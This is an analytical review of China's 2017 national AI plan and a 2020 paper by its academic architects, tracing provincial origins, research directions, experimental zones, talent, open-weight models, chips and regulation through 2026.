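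None of the published summaries of the 2020 paper mentions surveillance or military use, though the paper itself may discuss them. Both subjects matter in Chinese AI policy, and Khanal and colleagues counted 11 uses of "defence" and eight of "national security" in the plan. Someone who read only the summaries would think the plan was almost entirely civilian.

Roberts and colleagues worked from policy documents, press reports and other researchers' studies, and some of their evidence is weak. They cite a single reference for their claim that China's strategy for military AI is the most aggressive of any major power's. They also repeat an estimate that automation could displace a fifth of manufacturing jobs by 2030, "equating to 100 million workers". Those figures imply that China has 500 million manufacturing workers, well over half its workforce. Their account of privacy is better supported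 because it relies largely on the wording of the rules.

The insiders and outsiders more or less agree on the state of AI ethics. The 2020 paper lists ethical problems as unresolved, and Roberts and colleagues found mostly high-level principles that nobody had put into practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of "minimal regulation".

### Did the plan come from above or below?

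Zeng (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, went further than the "wish list" reading. He argued that the plan raised existing local initiatives to the national level and was not a top-down command. His main evidence is that many provinces had AI plans first. Ten provinces issued 11 plans in 2015 and seven issued nine in 2016, making 20 plans from 14 different provinces before the State Council published its own. All 14 issued further plans afterwards, and Zeng thinks some of these were old plans renamed to attract central money.

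He also added up the provinces' targets for 2020. Khanal and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a somewhat different set of provinces.

| Targets for 2020, in billion yuan | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | 150 | 1,000 |
| Provinces' total, Zeng | 344 | 2,000 |
| Provinces' total, Khanal and colleagues | 432 | 1,958 |

Both totals are rough. Some provinces set targets for later years, which Zeng used unchanged and Khanal and colleagues converted to 2020 values. Even so, Shanghai and Sichuan alone promised a combined 150 billion yuan of core industry, which equals the whole national target, and many provinces set no figure. An AI expert at a Chinese university told Zeng not to make a fuss about the numbers, since the industry's value depends on how one calculates it.

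The targets are good evidence of poor coordination but weaker evidence that the plan came from below, because officials in a command economy also overpromise to their superiors. The order of events doesn't settle the question either, because the central government had already promoted AI in 2015, in its "Internet Plus" guidelines and in Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for manufacturing. Zeng's own example of an early local initiative, a Guangdong plan for "intelligent manufacturing" from February 2016, may well have been a response to Made in China 2025. It also counts as an AI plan only under a broad definition of AI, and Zeng himself complains that the term is too vague.

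The history of the academy's study also weakens Zeng's argument, because the plan's five research directions came from Pan's group and nothing in his evidence traces them to a province. His argument works much better for industrial policy, where provinces offered tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to attract the same companies and engineers. Later data from Khanal and colleagues fit this division, with provincial documents referring far more often to services, applications and enterprises than to basic theory or core algorithms. Anhui gave competition with other provinces as a main reason for having a plan. Yet 24 provinces issued long-term AI plans that cite the national one, so the central government had some influence on them.

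Zeng also describes rivalry within the central government, where the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator competed for control of AI policy. The plan put its implementation office in the science ministry. According to an analysis Zeng cites, this gave the ministry influence over a research agenda that other ministries and scientists from the national academies had previously driven. Pan's group seems to have lost little, since the ministry kept the five directions and Pan came to head its advisory committee. But this history looks much less orderly than the sequence of meetings and approvals in Wu Fei's slides.

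### What insiders could know

People who helped to make a policy can know things that outsiders have to infer. Zeng could show that provincial plans came before the national one, but not whether its drafters had read them. Pan might know. He and Wu Fei could also explain why the programme had five directions and what the ministry hoped to get from each, and their co-authors from companies knew which applications customers were buying.

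They also had a stake in the plan's success. Pan advised the government on carrying it out, the state funded research in the academics' fields, and the company authors worked for firms that sold or used AI. Their admission that China lacked top talent and had an immature AI ecosystem is more credible because it does not make the programme look good, but they still had some interest in making it, since the remedies they proposed, more training and basic research, would bring money to universities. USTC's statement that the paper demonstrates China's international lead in industrial applications needs support from people with less to gain.

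Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, according to figures that Zeng quotes, and 336 technology start-ups closed that year. Wu, Pan and their colleagues submitted their manuscript in November 2019, during what the industry called a "capital winter". Zhu ran a start-up and must have known about it, but none of the summaries lists a shortage of money among the obstacles. The reason for the omission is hard to judge. The authors may have thought the downturn was temporary, or they may have preferred not to mention it in a paper meant to tell the world how well Chinese AI was doing.

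## How the paper's priorities and challenges have fared, 2020–2026

In May 2020, the month before the paper came out, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write articles without separate training for each task. Gong (2024), in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, treats GPT-3 as the start of a new stage. Typical applications in the previous stage, such as image recognition, only made judgements about data. An evaluation of the 2017 plan, in which Gong took part, found the plan on track in 2020, but neither the evaluation nor the paper could take much account of the new stage.

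### Large language models and the five directions

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. To predict well in medical articles, computer programs and novels, it has to learn a good deal about their subjects. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The method also works for pictures once another network has converted them into the same kind of numerical input as the text. A model trained on pictures and their captions learns to associate the word "dog" with what a dog looks like.

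General models have almost entirely absorbed cross-media intelligence as a research direction. Pan's example in 2016 was a program that could only describe video. According to Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, this Chinese model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned). It takes text and images together, and it also writes software and analyses company accounts.

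Big-data intelligence has had more mixed results. Pan wanted to turn data into explicit knowledge first, but language models keep most of what they learn in their parameters, where people cannot easily inspect it. Explicit knowledge has returned as a supplement to these models. *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to supply it, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program represents the user's question as a list of numbers, finds the documents whose numbers match it best, and adds them to the model's input. The operator can then update the system's knowledge by changing the documents instead of retraining the model.

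Wu Fei, Pan and Zhuang Yueting all co-wrote this survey, which claims less for logic rules than the 2017 survey did. In its Chinese version, Wu and colleagues write that hand-designed reasoning programs usually contain too few rules for harder scientific problems, and that researchers therefore turned to large neural networks.

One half of hybrid-augmented intelligence, keeping a person in the loop, now usually happens through conversation, in which the user reads a draft, objects and asks for another. The other half, building a model of human cognition into the machine, has mattered much less. Wu and colleagues still list brain-like AI among topics for future research.

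Language models mostly bypassed crowd intelligence. They learn from text that millions of people wrote, but nobody organised those people to solve a problem together, the way EyeWire organised its participants. The crowds in the 2024 survey consist largely of programs. For example, several models play the students and teachers in a virtual classroom, and in another case one model solves a mathematical problem and a second checks the answer.

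Autonomous systems are harder to train on existing data. Wu and colleagues point out that collecting good robot data is labour-intensive and that simulations differ from the real world. Pan's advice to automate vehicles rather than build artificial animals has worked in at least one industry. According to China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026), a Changsha institute runs the world's largest fleet of driverless mining trucks, whose transport efficiency is 4 per cent higher than that of trucks with drivers.

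### Where Pan and Wu stand now

Pan still gives each of the five directions its own chapter in *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. This is unsurprising, because the English volume presents the results of the academy's original study. The publisher credits Pan with "a pivotal role" in drafting the 2017 plan, which is consistent with Wu's account of the plan's origins but isn't independent support, since Pan is the publisher's own author.

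Pan's recent remarks respond more directly to language models. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025), he said in September 2025 that specialised large models were becoming more important. He worried that hallucinations, plausible but false statements produced by a model, could cause serious problems in engineering and science. As a remedy, he proposed training specialised models on professional and textbook-quality data.

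The worry was reasonable, especially for Chinese models at the time. That same month, HKU Business School's *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025) compared 37 Chinese and American models on questions in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5 took first and second place, in two different modes, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models close behind. The best Chinese models, from ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro series, scored well below them.

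A year later Moonshot reported a large improvement on questions designed to provoke mistakes. The share of false claims in its models' answers fell from 23.4 per cent for Kimi K3 to 8.3 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An answer to such a question with 20 claims would contain between one and two errors on average instead of nearly five. Moonshot ran the test itself, and one or two errors are still too many in a bridge design. But it achieved the reduction in a general model, which weakens the argument that reliability requires specialised ones.

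The case for small models is stronger on speed, cost and privacy. Wu and colleagues want them to work alongside large models. Wu's team at Zhejiang now describes its speciality as "cross-media model collaborative computing" and builds systems for education, law and science that divide work between a data centre and the user's device.

*Collaboration of Large Language Models and Small Recommendation Models for Device-Cloud Recommendation* (2025) shows how such a division can work in a shopping app. A large model in the cloud uses a customer's history to choose and rank a set of products. A small model on the phone then re-ranks them using what the customer has just done. If someone who normally buys novels starts looking at tents, the two rankings will diverge, and the system uses how much they differ to decide when to query the large model again. *Cloud-Device Collaborative Agents for Sequential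 Recommendation* (2025) argues that most designs of this kind fix in advance how the two models cooperate and adapt poorly to different users.

Some of the collaboration also happens inside large models. Wu and colleagues include "mixture of experts" models, in which a small network sends each input to the parts of the model that suit it best. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to work this way, since it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each token.

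In 2016, Pan forecast that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, or by 2076. That already looks much too cautious. Pan expected machines to pull ahead in separate specialised fields, but the fastest progress has come from single models that work across many fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 312 points above Kimi K3 on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on realistic office work. On the usual scale for such rankings, the newer model would win about 86 per cent of direct comparisons. The ranking compares models with one another, so it does not measure how close they are to people.

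### Platforms and zones

The science ministry came close to its target of about 20 experimental zones by 2023. China Daily reported 17 zones in December 2021. In May 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said there were 18 zones and 32 open innovation platforms, according to China Daily's *Regional AI hub plan in works to spur socioeconomic development* (2023). The number of platforms had more than doubled since the 2020 paper.

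Several economists have tried to measure what the zones achieved, mostly using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in zone cities after designation with the change elsewhere over the same period. Suppose an innovation index rises from 100 to 120 in zone cities and from 60 to 70 in other cities. The estimated effect of the policy is the extra 10 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have risen by the same amount without the policy. If the zone cities would have gained 18 points anyway, the policy added only 2.

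This is a serious problem here, because the ministry selected cities that already had large AI industries and strong research institutes. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, Luo Yaping and Wu Jianxian (2026) estimated that zone status raised a city's score for "new quality productive forces", an official term for technology-driven growth, by at least 5.84 per cent. The effect was greater in cities with more developed markets and stronger technology. If so, the policy helped most where conditions were already good, and the ministry would have trouble repeating the results in poorer cities.

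Estimates of the zones' effects can also vary greatly with how the comparison is made. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* examined how efficiently firms in 260 cities turned research into environmental innovation between 2011 and 2022. The first estimate of the zones' effect on this efficiency was 0.163. Controlling for firms' age, size, debt and other characteristics reduced it to 0.054. The last two versions gave 0.013 and 0.017, about a tenth of the first estimate but still statistically significant.

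Overlapping policies make it even harder to isolate the zones' effects. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* used the same method to study a separate scheme, the "pilot zones for the innovative application of AI". Beijing belonged to both schemes, according to the municipal government's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*. A study of either scheme could therefore credit it with results the other produced.

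*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) accounted for the effects of citywide policy more convincingly, though it asked a different question. It compared small areas of Chinese cities that had AI activity with nearby areas that had none. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI-active areas gained about 4.3 more new firms per quarter than their neighbours. A citywide policy would have affected both, so it cannot explain the gap, although support for particular business parks might. Part of the growth in new Chinese firms after 2022 may therefore be due more to ChatGPT, an American product, than to the plan.

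### Talent

Beijing's draft plan for 2023–2025 lists a shortage of high-level talent, weak original innovation and dependence on others for some core technologies among the city's main problems. The 2020 paper reportedly describes similar weaknesses. Beijing produced more AI papers than any other city in the world, so if it was short of leading specialists, less favoured cities probably were too.

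Universities have tried to train people and to bring them back from abroad. Wu's team lists five members who became nationally recognised young researchers at Zhejiang and five it recruited through a national programme for scientists overseas. Zhang Min, one of the recruits, earned a doctorate at Stony Brook University, did postdoctoral work at Harvard and held a research award from the US National Institutes of Health. Fan Hehe came via Sydney, Singapore and Carnegie Mellon University. The team's membership suggests that foreign training remained valuable to a leading Chinese group, though one successful team is not enough to judge how many Chinese researchers stay abroad.

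The team has also worked to train more specialists. Wu runs a core introductory AI course under an education ministry programme, and Chen Jingyuan helps lead a general AI course that reaches more than 700 Zhejiang undergraduates a year. More graduates will not by themselves end a shortage of top researchers, who also need laboratories, computing power and freedom to pursue uncertain ideas.

### Open models and chips

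China's AI ecosystem has improved most visibly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so others can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

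The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. All three comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

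Small firms can build products on open-weight models, so these models do part of the job that the ministry gave its platforms. The leading Chinese open-weight model came from Moonshot, which did not exist when the ministry chose its first 15 platform companies. The scheme may still have helped indirectly by training engineers or creating customers.

High-end chips remain a much greater weakness. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found that the government was pursuing self-reliance at every level of AI technology in response to American export controls. RAND's *Full Stack* found that Chinese models were closing the gap with the best American ones, but that China allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently. Limited computing power forced companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions.

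### From ethical principles to binding rules

On 15 August 2023 China brought in binding measures for generative AI services offered to the public, going beyond the principles of 2019. Providers must obtain consent for personal information in training data, take steps against discrimination, protect users' privacy and label artificial images and video. They must also follow "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens the political system. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Regulators can inspect providers and punish violations.

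Power had also shifted among government bodies. The Carnegie Endowment names the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, but the internet regulator led the 2023 measures, and the science ministry was one of six other bodies that joined it. The regulator's lead role helps explain why the measures give so much weight to controlling public information.

The measures cover bias, privacy and other problems that the paper, judging by its references, seems to have discussed. Their limits resemble those that Roberts and colleagues found in earlier privacy rules. They exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so they apparently would not apply to an authority that used a model to analyse its own records.

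Technical solutions to the privacy problem have also proved less complete than they seemed in 2020. Wu and colleagues now warn that federated learning, which Zhuang and colleagues had recommended, can leak private records, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original data from the model updates that organisations share. Adding random noise makes this harder but can make the model less accurate. A dishonest participant can also damage the shared model by sending harmful updates.

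### Industry size and "AI Plus"

According to official figures, China reached the plan's 2025 target for the core AI industry at least three years early. The target was more than 400 billion yuan, and the science ministry put the industry above 500 billion in 2022, with more than 4,200 companies. From that level, it would need to grow by only about 9 per cent a year to reach the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan.

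This success depends heavily on what the ministry counts, and officials who want to show progress have a reason to define the core industry broadly. The official total for 2022 exceeded the provinces' combined targets for 2020, which had looked inflated compared with the national target. Either the provinces had judged the industry better than the central government, or both later used a broad definition.

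Meeting the target does not prove that the plan caused the growth. AI industries also grew in other countries, and RAND attributes most of China's progress to innovation by private firms, with help from the state. The government probably sped up this growth by paying for research, training and computing power, but nobody can observe how large the industry would have become without the plan.

The government has shifted its emphasis from building an AI industry to using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" initiative is part of the national five-year plan for 2026–2030. Chen Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told China Daily that a pharmaceutical company in Hunan had used AI to cut the time for monthly production scheduling from three days to under 30 minutes and had raised output by 33 per cent. Scheduling software alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase.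 Manufacturing is central to Chen's case for the initiative, but the summaries of the 2020 paper do not mention it. Chen also called for more work on high-end chips and basic algorithms. Chen wanted faster progress on legal and ethical rules as well, although the 2017 AI development plan had set 2025 as the date for an initial body of AI law.
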